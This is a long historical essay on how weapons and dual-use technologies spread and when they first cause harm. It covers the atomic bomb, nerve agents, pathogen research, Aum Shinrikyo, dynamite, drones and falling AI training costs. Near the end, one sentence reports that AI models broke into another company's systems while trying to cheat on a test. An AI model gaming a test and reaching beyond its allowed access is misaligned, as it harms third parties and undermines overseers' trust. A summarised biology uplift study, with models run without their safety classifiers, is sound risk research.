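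In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, warned his superiors that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German programme. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, thinks his fear was genuine but notes that it also served his aim of getting more support for the American work. British intelligence concluded at the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. Groves would not rely on that, because failure to find a German bomb did not prove there was none. In November 1944 American investigators who had followed the troops into Europe reached the same conclusion as the British. Only one scientist at Los Alamos, Joseph Rotblat, left because his reason for being there no longer applied.

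Fear of a German bomb explains the project's size and speed, but not the bombing of Hiroshima. Wellerstein describes how a weapon meant to deter Germany gradually became one for first use against a country that had no atomic bomb and no prospect of one. The main argument for using it was that an invasion of Japan would kill more people. Ord adds some less noble reasons, including a wish to end the war before the Soviet Union joined it. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that summer, also told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

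By 1945 the American government had little reluctance about bombing cities. In March its aircraft had killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single raid with ordinary bombs. Ord's figures suggest that an atomic bomb cost at least as much as the same explosive power in TNT. But it allowed one aeroplane to destroy a city, and nobody had seen anything like it.

Some of the scientists tried to prevent or delay the attack. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a committee at the Chicago laboratory under the chemist and physicist James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior scientists, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, looked for a demonstration that would make Japan surrender and reluctantly decided there was none. On 17 July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition to President Truman.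 It mainly demanded that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had first published its terms for Japan in detail (Glaser 2025, *Scientists, Engineers, and the Challenges of Technologies That Impact Everyone*). The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman.

The petition is dated the day after Trinity, less than three weeks before Hiroshima. That left hardly any time for objections, and most people who might have objected did not know the bomb existed. The scientists who did know had been thinking about its consequences for years, but Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime research, had told them early on to leave policy alone. Ord considers that a serious mistake.

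### Why Germany did not build one

*Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of the wartime reactor projects, reports that a secret conference in Berlin on 29 April 1939 recommended securing Germany's uranium and banning its export. Two rival programmes followed, one of them run by the army, which later ordered the other to stop and took its uranium. AIP notes that Germany had the only military research effort on fission when war broke out, and that its conquests then brought it the world's richest supplies of uranium. By July 1940 German physicists had worked out that a reactor could produce material for a bomb. In April 1942 they passed an important test on the way to a working reactor, three months before the Americans did.

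The German army had already lost interest in the uranium project. On 5 December 1941 Erich Schumann, the physicist in charge of the work at Army Ordnance, wrote to the research institutes that it could be justified only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". Eleven days later the army decided to cut the project's funding severely and hand it back to a civilian council. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), an account sympathetic to Heisenberg, the project's best-known physicist, says that he had by then judged a bomb possible in principle but many years away, beyond Germany's means in wartime and probably beyond its enemies' too.

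Heisenberg may have been right about Germany, but he was wrong about the United States. Wellerstein points out that the two countries knew roughly the same amount in 1942. The Americans then moved from research to production, while the Germans decided that building a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

Ord notes that Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project, which suggests that a lack of money was not what kept it from building a bomb. He puts more weight on a shortage of outstanding scientists, which the Nazis had caused themselves. Half the German nuclear physicists whose work others cited before 1933 had emigrated, and some of them, such as Peierls, worked on the Allied bomb. In *Mark Walker, Hitler’s Atomic Bomb*, a review of a recent history, Reed (2025) lists poor coordination, low priority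 and limited resources among the causes. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg also held back on purpose. The army's decision is enough to explain why there was no large programme, although a larger one might have failed too.

### Would the bomb have come later without the scientists?

Einstein came to regret his letter to Roosevelt. If he had known that the Germans would fail, he told *Newsweek* in 1947, "I would have done nothing." He was assuming that the letter had made a large difference, but the evidence for this is rather weak, since the letter led to a slow-moving committee and a small amount of funding.

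Frisch, Peierls and Oliphant have a better claim. Their work and lobbying came just before the American programme expanded, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Groves said at different times that the help was "not vital" and that without it there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker gives similar importance to the fear of Germany, because he finds it hard to imagine the American government spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project.

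Even if the émigrés in Britain and America had kept silent, others would have raised the idea of an atomic bomb sooner or later, and someone would very likely have built one. After the war, people often asked Frisch why he had not dropped the subject. He answered that the idea was "reasonably obvious" and that some German had very probably had it too. He was right, since all five of the major powers that Ord studied, including Japan and the Soviet Union, began work on a bomb during the war.

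The scientists' advocacy probably brought the bomb forward, though nobody can say by how many years. In peacetime it would have been much harder to persuade Congress to pay for such large factories when nobody knew whether they would produce a weapon. The advocacy may also have affected whether the bomb was used in 1945, since even a short delay could have prevented that. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, and the Americans were planning to invade in November. If the bomb had been ready a year later, the war would very likely have been over, with no obvious occasion to use it. The first harm might then have come in some later war, or not at all.

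### The Soviet test and the spread to other states

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. It had set up a nuclear programme in 1939, but the German invasion in 1941 interrupted the work. The programme resumed in earnest in 1943 with about 20 scientists.

The Soviet Union also had very good spies. John Cairncross, the private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, around the time the American scientists first saw the results. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, later handed over detailed documents on the implosion bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies supplied 10,000 typed pages in all. They seldom spied for money. Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better, and for most of this period the Soviet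 Union was an ally.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The higher figure rests mainly on the Soviets learning from spies in March 1943 that plutonium offered a second route to a bomb. Otherwise they would have read this in August 1945, when the American government published an official account of its bomb project. The uranium that Soviet troops found in Germany was about as valuable to the programme as the secrets. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the programme, said it brought his first plutonium reactor forward by about a year.

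Before Hiroshima, any government that paid for a bomb programme risked spending a fortune and getting nothing. The bombing showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible, and Stalin expanded the Soviet programme at once.

Even so, the Soviets took longer than the Americans. Trinity came less than three years after Groves took charge in September 1942. The Soviets needed four years from Hiroshima, although they had the secrets and proof that a bomb would work. Their country was devastated and short of uranium, and they had to build the same kinds of factories as the Americans. Wellerstein has seen estimates that they used about 600,000 people, somewhat more than his figure for the Americans. The British did not test a bomb until 1952, although their scientists had worked at Los Alamos. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964.

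Some people had tried to prevent this competition. In 1944 Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, in the hope of agreeing on joint control. Roosevelt was interested but Churchill was not. Ord observes that little would have been lost, since Stalin's spies had already told him about the bomb. In June 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international authority would have overseen all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted its own bomb and refused to give up its veto over the authority.

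### No wartime use since 1945

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since Nagasaki. Few people in 1945 would have predicted this. The three main explanations are compatible with each other.

Deterrence is the most familiar explanation for why states have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. A state that expects nuclear retaliation has a strong reason not to strike first. Szilard and others suggested during the Second World War that the weapon might be terrible enough to bring peace, as Orville Wright had said of the aeroplane. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, that hope has held up better than Wright's did. But deterrence does not easily explain restraint towards countries that could not retaliate. After the war, the United States had a monopoly until 1949 but did not use nuclear weapons, and it later lost a war in Vietnam without using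 them. The Soviet Union also lost a war in Afghanistan without using them.

Those cases are the best evidence for a nuclear *taboo*. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that leaders came to regard nuclear weapons as unusable even where they might have been effective. In July 1945 the physicist Edward Teller argued that using a bomb might have this result, because people would see how terrible it was. Most of his colleagues expected the first use to make later ones easier. The record so far supports Teller's view about use, though the arms race that the others feared also happened. A taboo is difficult to test, however, because leaders also had practical reasons for restraint, such as a lack of suitable targets and the fear of drawing in another nuclear power.

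The third explanation is *luck*. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Neither deterrence nor a taboo offers much protection against such a mistake.

The absence of nuclear use since 1945 makes a high annual risk unlikely, but it is consistent with either a small risk or a negligible one. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding it for 81 years. At 2 per cent a year, that chance would have been about 20 per cent. Conditions are also changing. According to Glaser, the number of nuclear weapons in the world has begun to rise for the first time since the end of the Cold War.

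## Nerve agents and engineered pathogens: long delays and harm that has not come

The German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in December 1936 while looking for a better insecticide. Nerve agents stop the body from controlling its muscles, including those used for breathing, and can kill within minutes. Germany later developed others, including sarin, and by the end of the Second World War it had 7,000 tons of tabun-filled shells and bombs, according to HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*. It never used them. The first use of a nerve agent in war came in March 1984, when Iraq attacked Iranian forces with tabun (Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Programs*). That was more than 47 years after Schrader's discovery, while the atomic bomb took six and a half years from the discovery of fission.

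Since 2001, scientists have published several experiments on viruses that alarmed governments, but no one is known to have used any of the results to do harm.

### Why Germany did not use its nerve agents

Germany did not use nerve agents in the Second World War, although it had them and its government had very few scruples. Historians give several reasons, which apply to different stages of the war.

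Chlorine had suited the trenches of 1915, but the German army of 1939–42 depended on moving fast, and gas would have slowed it down. According to a 1971 history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gas would have contaminated ground the Germans needed to cross and taken up space on stretched supply lines. The German general Hermann Ochsner wrote that in Russia gas "could only have reduced the speed" of the advance.

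Gas would have been more useful to Germany once it was on the defensive. Sir Anthony Buzzard, a British officer on the committee that considered the question in 1943, recalled that its members thought gas would have been decisive against the Normandy landings. But by then the Allies controlled the air, and Churchill had promised in May 1942 that if Hitler used gas on the Soviet Union, Britain would use it "far and wide" against military targets in Germany. In 1945, 25 million Germans still had no gas mask. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, testified at Nuremberg that sensible army people thought gas warfare "utterly insane" because German cities would suffer for it.

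The Germans also wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents. Otto Ambros, a senior chemist at IG Farben, described one source of this belief to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. By his account, he told Hitler at a conference on 15 May 1943 that stocks of most gases were less than half of what the General Staff wanted. Hitler replied that Germany at least had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros answered that he had reason to think other countries knew of tabun and could soon copy it and make far more.

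In fact, the Allies knew nothing about tabun until they captured some in the last weeks of the war. The chemist Frank Dinan told HistoryNet that Ambros probably misled Hitler on purpose. Ambros had claimed that tabun had appeared in print by 1902, but Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of it. Ambros was on trial when he gave his account, so he had reason to present himself as the man who prevented gas warfare. But an honest mistake is also plausible. According to a story SIPRI repeats, German experts noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on insecticides and concluded that they must have found nerve agents, when the Americans were actually keeping quiet about DDT.

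The Allies had mustard gas and the bombers to deliver it, so Dinan's further claim that they could not have retaliated in kind is true only of nerve agents. Ambros himself expected the Allies to be able to make more mustard gas than Germany could. Hitler would therefore have had a good reason to hold back even if he had known that only Germany had nerve agents.

Hitler's own feelings are harder to assess. British mustard gas had injured him in October 1918, and German officers assumed he would never start a gas war. His regime murdered Jews in gas chambers, so any aversion he had was limited to the battlefield. There is inconclusive evidence that he authorised using gas in the last months of the war, but some writers say he kept refusing. Ambros testified that it was Goebbels, Bormann and Ley who favoured using it, and that the idea came up again in August 1944. Bangor Daily News' *Hitler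 gassed Jews during WWII but refused to use sarin against military* (2017) still called his reluctance "an enduring mystery".

Most German generals were not interested in gas. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that armed forces plan little for weapons that do not fit their idea of how to fight. A study of American policy that SIPRI cites found that this mattered more than fear of retaliation. For Germany the two are difficult to separate, because an army that has not prepared for gas also has the most to lose by starting a gas war. The need for speed seems enough to explain why Germany did not use gas in the early years of the war, and fear of Allied bombers why it did not in the later years. The Germans feared that the Allies would respond with a similar weapon, a risk the Americans did not face when they bombed Hiroshima.

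### Iraq, 1984–88

Iran could not respond with chemical weapons, at least at first. According to the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*, Iran built up its own chemical weapons in reaction to Iraq's. Iraq had begun with riot-control agents in 1982 and moved on to mustard gas in 1983. After the war, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had used 140 tons of tabun and 600 tons of sarin.

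Other governments did little to penalize Iraq for using chemical weapons. The UN Secretary-General formally accused Iraq in March 1986, two years after the first tabun attack, but Iraq kept using them until the war ended in August 1988. In March 1988, Iraqi forces killed about 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja, in what the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024) describes as the largest chemical attack on a civilian area in history.

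Technical difficulty explains little of the 47-year delay. Germany could make nerve agents in bulk by the middle of the Second World War, and both superpowers stockpiled them during the Cold War. The delay ended when a state that had nerve agents was fighting a desperate war against an enemy it did not fear.

### What Aum Shinrikyo had and what it achieved

The next user was a non-state group, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which grew out of a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse. He decided to bring it about after the sect spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won almost no votes.

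Few private groups have had Aum Shinrikyo's resources. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995, with some two dozen properties and offices in three other countries. It bought a surplus military helicopter from the former Soviet Union, and land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. History of War's *Aum Shinrikyo Cult/Terrorist Organisation* gives estimates of its assets from $300 million to $1 billion, a range too wide to be of much use. It also reports that the group recruited trained scientists and graduate students. The group's engineers built a chemical weapons plant inside a building they passed off as a shrine.

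With all this, Aum killed about two dozen people with nerve agents. On 27 June 1994 members released sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people and harming more than 500. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, and a fourteenth victim died in 2020. These were the first lethal nerve agent attacks by anyone other than a state, according to Wikipedia's *Aum Shinrikyo and weapons of mass destruction*. They were terrible crimes but far from a global catastrophe. A month after the Tokyo attack, an American with one main accomplice and a home-made truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City.

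Aum's biological weapons caused even less harm. The sect tried to spread botulinum toxin in 1990 and 1993, and anthrax in 1993. It produced tons of material and sprayed it around Tokyo, at targets including the parliament and the Imperial Palace. As far as anyone can tell, nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. Asahara eventually concluded that the American government had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

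### Tacit knowledge and organisation

A common explanation for Aum's failure in biology is that it lacked *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed Aum members in prison, makes this point in Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He says that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The head of Aum's biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and virology but had little experience with bacteria.

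Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) makes the argument more generally in *Barriers to bioweapons*. She concludes from studies of past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, that a group can gather all the information and expertise it needs and still fail. Skills have to pass between people who work together, and whether they do depends on how the programme is run.

Aum ran its programme very badly. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), in *Aum Shinrikyo’s Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, blame fantastical thinking, ideology and a capricious leadership. Members visited an archive in Serbia to read about earthquake machines. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, the sect dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, and many workers at the production sites probably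 did not know what they were making. Such secrecy makes it hard to learn from colleagues' mistakes.

It is therefore unclear how much of the failure was due to a lack of skill. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks bungling mattered about as much as the difficulty of the task. He also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if Aum had solved one problem, several others would still have stopped it. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes from the same history that mass-casualty biological weapons may be far harder to make than people claim. That may be right, but Aum is a poor test of what a more sensible group could do, since it also searched for earthquake machines.

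### Five experiments that caused alarm

While terrorists were failing with existing pathogens, scientists were publishing work that seemed to make it possible to create new pathogens or revive extinct ones. In the best-known case, Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra altered the mousepox virus, hoping to control mouse populations by making the animals infertile. The altered virus instead killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and about half of those that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox.

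| Result | Main fear | Official response | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox that killed vaccinated mice (2001) | A similar change could help smallpox defeat its vaccine | A US National Academies committee proposed reviewing such experiments in advance, and the government set up an advisory board | Almost 26 years |
| Poliovirus built from its published genetic sequence (2002) | Someone could bring back an eradicated virus | A resolution in Congress criticised its publication; in 2010 the government asked DNA suppliers to screen orders | 24 years |
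| Reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus (2005) | An accident, or a copy in the wrong hands | The advisory board backed publication, and the government put the virus under strict controls | 21 years |
| H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets (2012) | A deadly flu that spreads between people | The board asked for details to be withheld, then changed its mind | 14 years |
| Horsepox virus built from synthetic DNA (2018) | Someone could do the same with smallpox | A World Health Organization committee reviewed the work before publication | Almost 9 years |

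None of the five is known to have been used maliciously. Some of the warnings were as strong as any now made about AI. In October 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the genome of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, was in some ways more dangerous than publishing the design of an atomic bomb.

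The H5N1 papers caused the longest dispute. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. In December 2011 the American advisory board asked the two teams to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Flu researchers then announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it lasted a year. In March 2012 the board approved revised versions of both papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal, much as it would for dual-use equipment. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused its funding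 for some experiments of this kind.

Perhaps the controls worked, or perhaps nobody with bad intentions had the skill to use the papers. Somebody may also have used them in secret, and a state could be doing so now. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

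The horsepox work is the most direct evidence on how much skill is needed. The World Health Organization's committee on smallpox research noted that the work had not required exceptional skill, much money or much time. But David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta, who did it, had worked on related viruses for years. Skills that seem unexceptional to a committee of virologists may be well beyond a terrorist.

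### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill in the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The attack used nothing from any of these papers. Armies had studied anthrax as a weapon since before the Second World War, and the attacker did not need to alter it.

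The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, one man succeeded where Aum's whole programme had failed, because he already had the skill, the bacteria and a properly equipped laboratory.

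This supports the view that skill is a real barrier, though not to people who already have it. The number of potential attackers then depends on how many people have the training and how many of them want to kill. A new discovery would add to the danger mainly by giving the skill to people who lack it.

### A trial with 153 novices

AI models are the obvious candidate for that, since they can explain each step, answer questions and look at photographs of what went wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this help works in a real laboratory. The study, run in the summer of 2025, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other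 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

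Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI clearly did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but so few people in either group succeeded that the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

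The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In a later analysis, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

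Tacit knowledge explains part of this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because copying a movement is easier than following a description of one. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

Other findings fit the explanation less well. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it even without AI. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave wrong answers about the genetic sequences and supplies involved. Better models could correct these factual errors without anyone gaining hands-on skill.

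AI already made a large difference on purely written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and related computer work from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. Comparing the two studies suggests that much of this benefit disappears in laboratory work, but their tasks differed too much to quantify the loss.

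The trial also left out some difficulties of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through to the end. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. Some participants hardly used the AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed it a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

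### Real barriers or an unfinished wait

People who think the barriers are real can point to many failed predictions. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), written roughly 25 years after Aum was active, looks back on forecasts that several senior American figures made after the Tokyo attack. They expected a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. In 2008 an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one (Adalja, 2015, *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*), but it did not happen. In an interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that AI will not remove the barriers either, because new tools need new expertise. The participants who struggled to get useful answers from their models are some evidence for her view, though AI tools have so far become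 easier to use each year.

The other reading is that the harm is still to come. Nerve agents, like chlorine before them, went unused in war for decades until an army had a reason to use them. A forecast of harm that has not come true by its deadline may be wrong only about the timing. Reasonable people disagree about how much years without harm should count as evidence that it will not come.

The two readings are compatible, and each is probably partly right. The skill and organisation required seem to have kept biological attacks rare, since groups have tried to carry them out and failed. But those requirements don't explain Germany's restraint, which depended on a fear of retaliation that a sect wanting the world to end does not share. If AI or anything else makes the skills easier to acquire, the remaining protection will be that few people want to use them and that those people may be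 caught in time.

That chance was poor in Aum's case. When members sprayed what they hoped was anthrax from a rooftop in a residential part of Tokyo in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack on the underground nearly two years later.

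## How a capability spreads from its first holders to others

The United States built the first atomic bombs and used them itself, whereas German chemists developed the nerve agents that Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo later used to kill people.

How soon a technology's pioneer does harm with it depends mostly on whether the pioneer wants to. Anyone else who wants to do harm must first get the technology, and that wait is likely to matter more for AI models that find software flaws. The companies with the best models have little reason to steal, though they can still do damage by accident. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a test. But most people who would use such a model for theft or sabotage cannot build one, so they have to wait until somebody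 sells, leaks or publishes it.

### Money and reorganisation

Some ways of fighting spread quickly from one army to the next, while others hardly spread at all. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) attributes the difference to how much money an adopter needs to buy or build the technology and how much it must change the way it recruits, trains and operates. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*.

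The financial barrier to adopting a technology depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology has commercial or military origins. Stealth aircraft have only military uses, so few countries can copy them, whereas railways spread around the world because merchants wanted to ship goods. The organisational barrier depends on how much the technology upsets an organisation's idea of its main job and the standing of its most important people, such as the fighter pilots in an air force.

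Aircraft carriers are demanding on both counts. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was so good at using battleships that it saw aircraft mainly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed. Most other countries bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead.

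Nuclear weapons are expensive but require much less reorganisation. According to Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz expected more countries to acquire them over time because the cost falls as knowledge spreads and more scientists gain experience, a state can pay for its programme gradually, and even a crude bomb is a formidable weapon. But many countries that could afford nuclear weapons have preferred to rely on an alliance with the United States, so the theory is better at identifying who could adopt a weapon than who will.

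Suicide bombing is the opposite case, since it costs little but requires a group to change how it works. Horowitz uses this to explain why al-Qaeda adopted it while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had long experience of other methods, did not. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, object that he measured a group's flexibility by its age, and say size would be a better guide. The objection is serious because it is hard to tell whether an organisation can change until it has tried, and a different measure might give a different result. The IRA and ETA may also have avoided suicide bombing because they worried about losing popular support.

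Aum Shinrikyo fits the theory rather well, since it had plenty of money but was too badly run to make good use of it.

### Dynamite: 1867 to 1870 and 1881

Aum tried to make weapons that normally come from state programmes, but most violent groups use things already on sale. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, distinguishes closed technologies, such as nuclear weapons and radar, from open ones. Closed technologies are expensive and difficult to build, and governments keep them secret. Open technologies spread through ordinary commerce, and their makers want as many customers as possible. People can use them without understanding how they work, and hobbyists find uses that the inventor never considered.

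Her main historical example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867. Nitroglycerine, a powerful explosive, was already available, but it was dangerous to move and handle. Dynamite was the first stable high explosive that people could set off safely, so others could use it from the beginning, unlike the Wrights' first aeroplane.

Nobel was also much keener than the Wrights to show his invention to strangers. In 1868 he travelled around Britain with a suitcase full of dynamite, giving demonstrations in mining districts and inviting the press, as Lundström recounts in *Alfred Nobel’s dynamite companies*. Within ten years he had a stake in 16 explosives factories in 14 countries. He could not keep the business to himself, because no patent protected dynamite in Germany for most of the 1870s. Eight other German companies began making it, and prices fell when they competed with Nobel's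 company in Britain. Cronin notes that people in Oregon could buy dynamite for 36 cents a pound.

Armies were the first to use dynamite as a weapon. Live Science's *Happy Birthday, Dynamite* dates the explosive's first use in a bomb to 1870, during the Franco-Prussian War, about three years after the patent.

Revolutionaries took longer to use dynamite. In February 1880 a Russian group called Narodnaya Volya, or People's Will, set off dynamite in the Winter Palace, killing several guards but missing Tsar Alexander II. In March 1881, about 14 years after dynamite was patented, members of the group killed him with a bomb. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book on the subject, describes the assassination as an early use of dynamite.

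Bombings then became common. Irish republicans attacked London and other British cities between 1881 and 1885, and in 1886 somebody threw a bomb at police in Haymarket Square, Chicago. Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a factory making high explosives. This suggests the supply of explosives mattered a great deal. But the factories stood near mines and industrial cities, which also had many discontented workers and potential targets, so we cannot tell from distance alone how many bombings the factories made possible.

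According to Cronin, European governments reduced the number of bombings by regulating explosives, which is a better reason to think supply mattered. The United States did not regulate them and had 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. Hammes adds that the American attacks continued until the country dealt with the social grievances behind them, so regulation may not have been the only difference.

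Dynamite was already on the market in much of Europe by 1873, so supply does not explain why the tsar's killers struck in 1881. They also needed a movement that believed in assassination. Hammes describes how each success drew more people to anarchism, and they in turn carried out more bombings. Telegraph cables and popular newspapers spread news of the attacks. As with chlorine, people could have used the technology for a new kind of attack long before anyone did.

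### Consumer drones: 2010 to 2016

Small drones took less time to reach a violent group. In 2010, the French company Parrot began selling the AR.Drone, a four-rotor aircraft that customers flew with a phone. In January 2013, the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, which was ready to fly almost straight from the box and could carry a small camera.

The Islamic State used small drones for reconnaissance before it used them as weapons. In October 2016, Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq brought down a drone the size of a model aeroplane and took it back to their post. It exploded as they took it apart, killing two of them. This was about six years after the AR.Drone went on sale and less than four years after the Phantom did.

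The first harm may have come earlier, in 2015, if it includes destroying property. Hammes reports that between 2015 and 2017 separatists in Ukraine used small drones to drop incendiary grenades on four ammunition depots, destroying hundreds of thousands of tons of ammunition. The Islamic State used both commercial and home-made drones, which makes it even harder to say when a consumer product first became a weapon.

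After the first attack, the group improved quickly. By 2017 it could fly 70 drone missions in 24 hours, which almost stopped the Iraqi army from moving. The Iraqis could fire back only with small arms, which rarely worked against drones.

Cronin writes that such groups look for weapons that are cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and useful in many situations. Dynamite and drones both fit this description. She observes that insurgents have seldom used the most advanced technology of their day, and have more often found an unexpected use for something common. If she is right, the date a product becomes common is a better guide to when such groups will use it than the date it was invented.

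### Why AI capabilities become cheaper

AI has features of both closed and open technologies. Applying his theory to AI in 2018, Horowitz noted that training an advanced system takes a lot of expensive hardware, which would slow its spread. But a trained system is software and needs far less computing power to run. He could not tell which would matter more. If companies in most countries still could not get the hardware, he expected AI to spread only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage.

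The cost of training an AI model to a given level of performance has fallen steeply. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training a program to sort photographs into categories. Reaching 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The cost fell because the computation AI chips delivered per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for this task about every nine months.

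Pilz and colleagues express this as

*p = f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money spent on training, *f*ₕ converts money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance, *p*. Both conversions improve over time, with two results. A given level of performance needs less money, so more people can reach it. This is the *access effect*. A given amount of money also buys more performance, including for those who were already ahead, and this is the *performance effect*.

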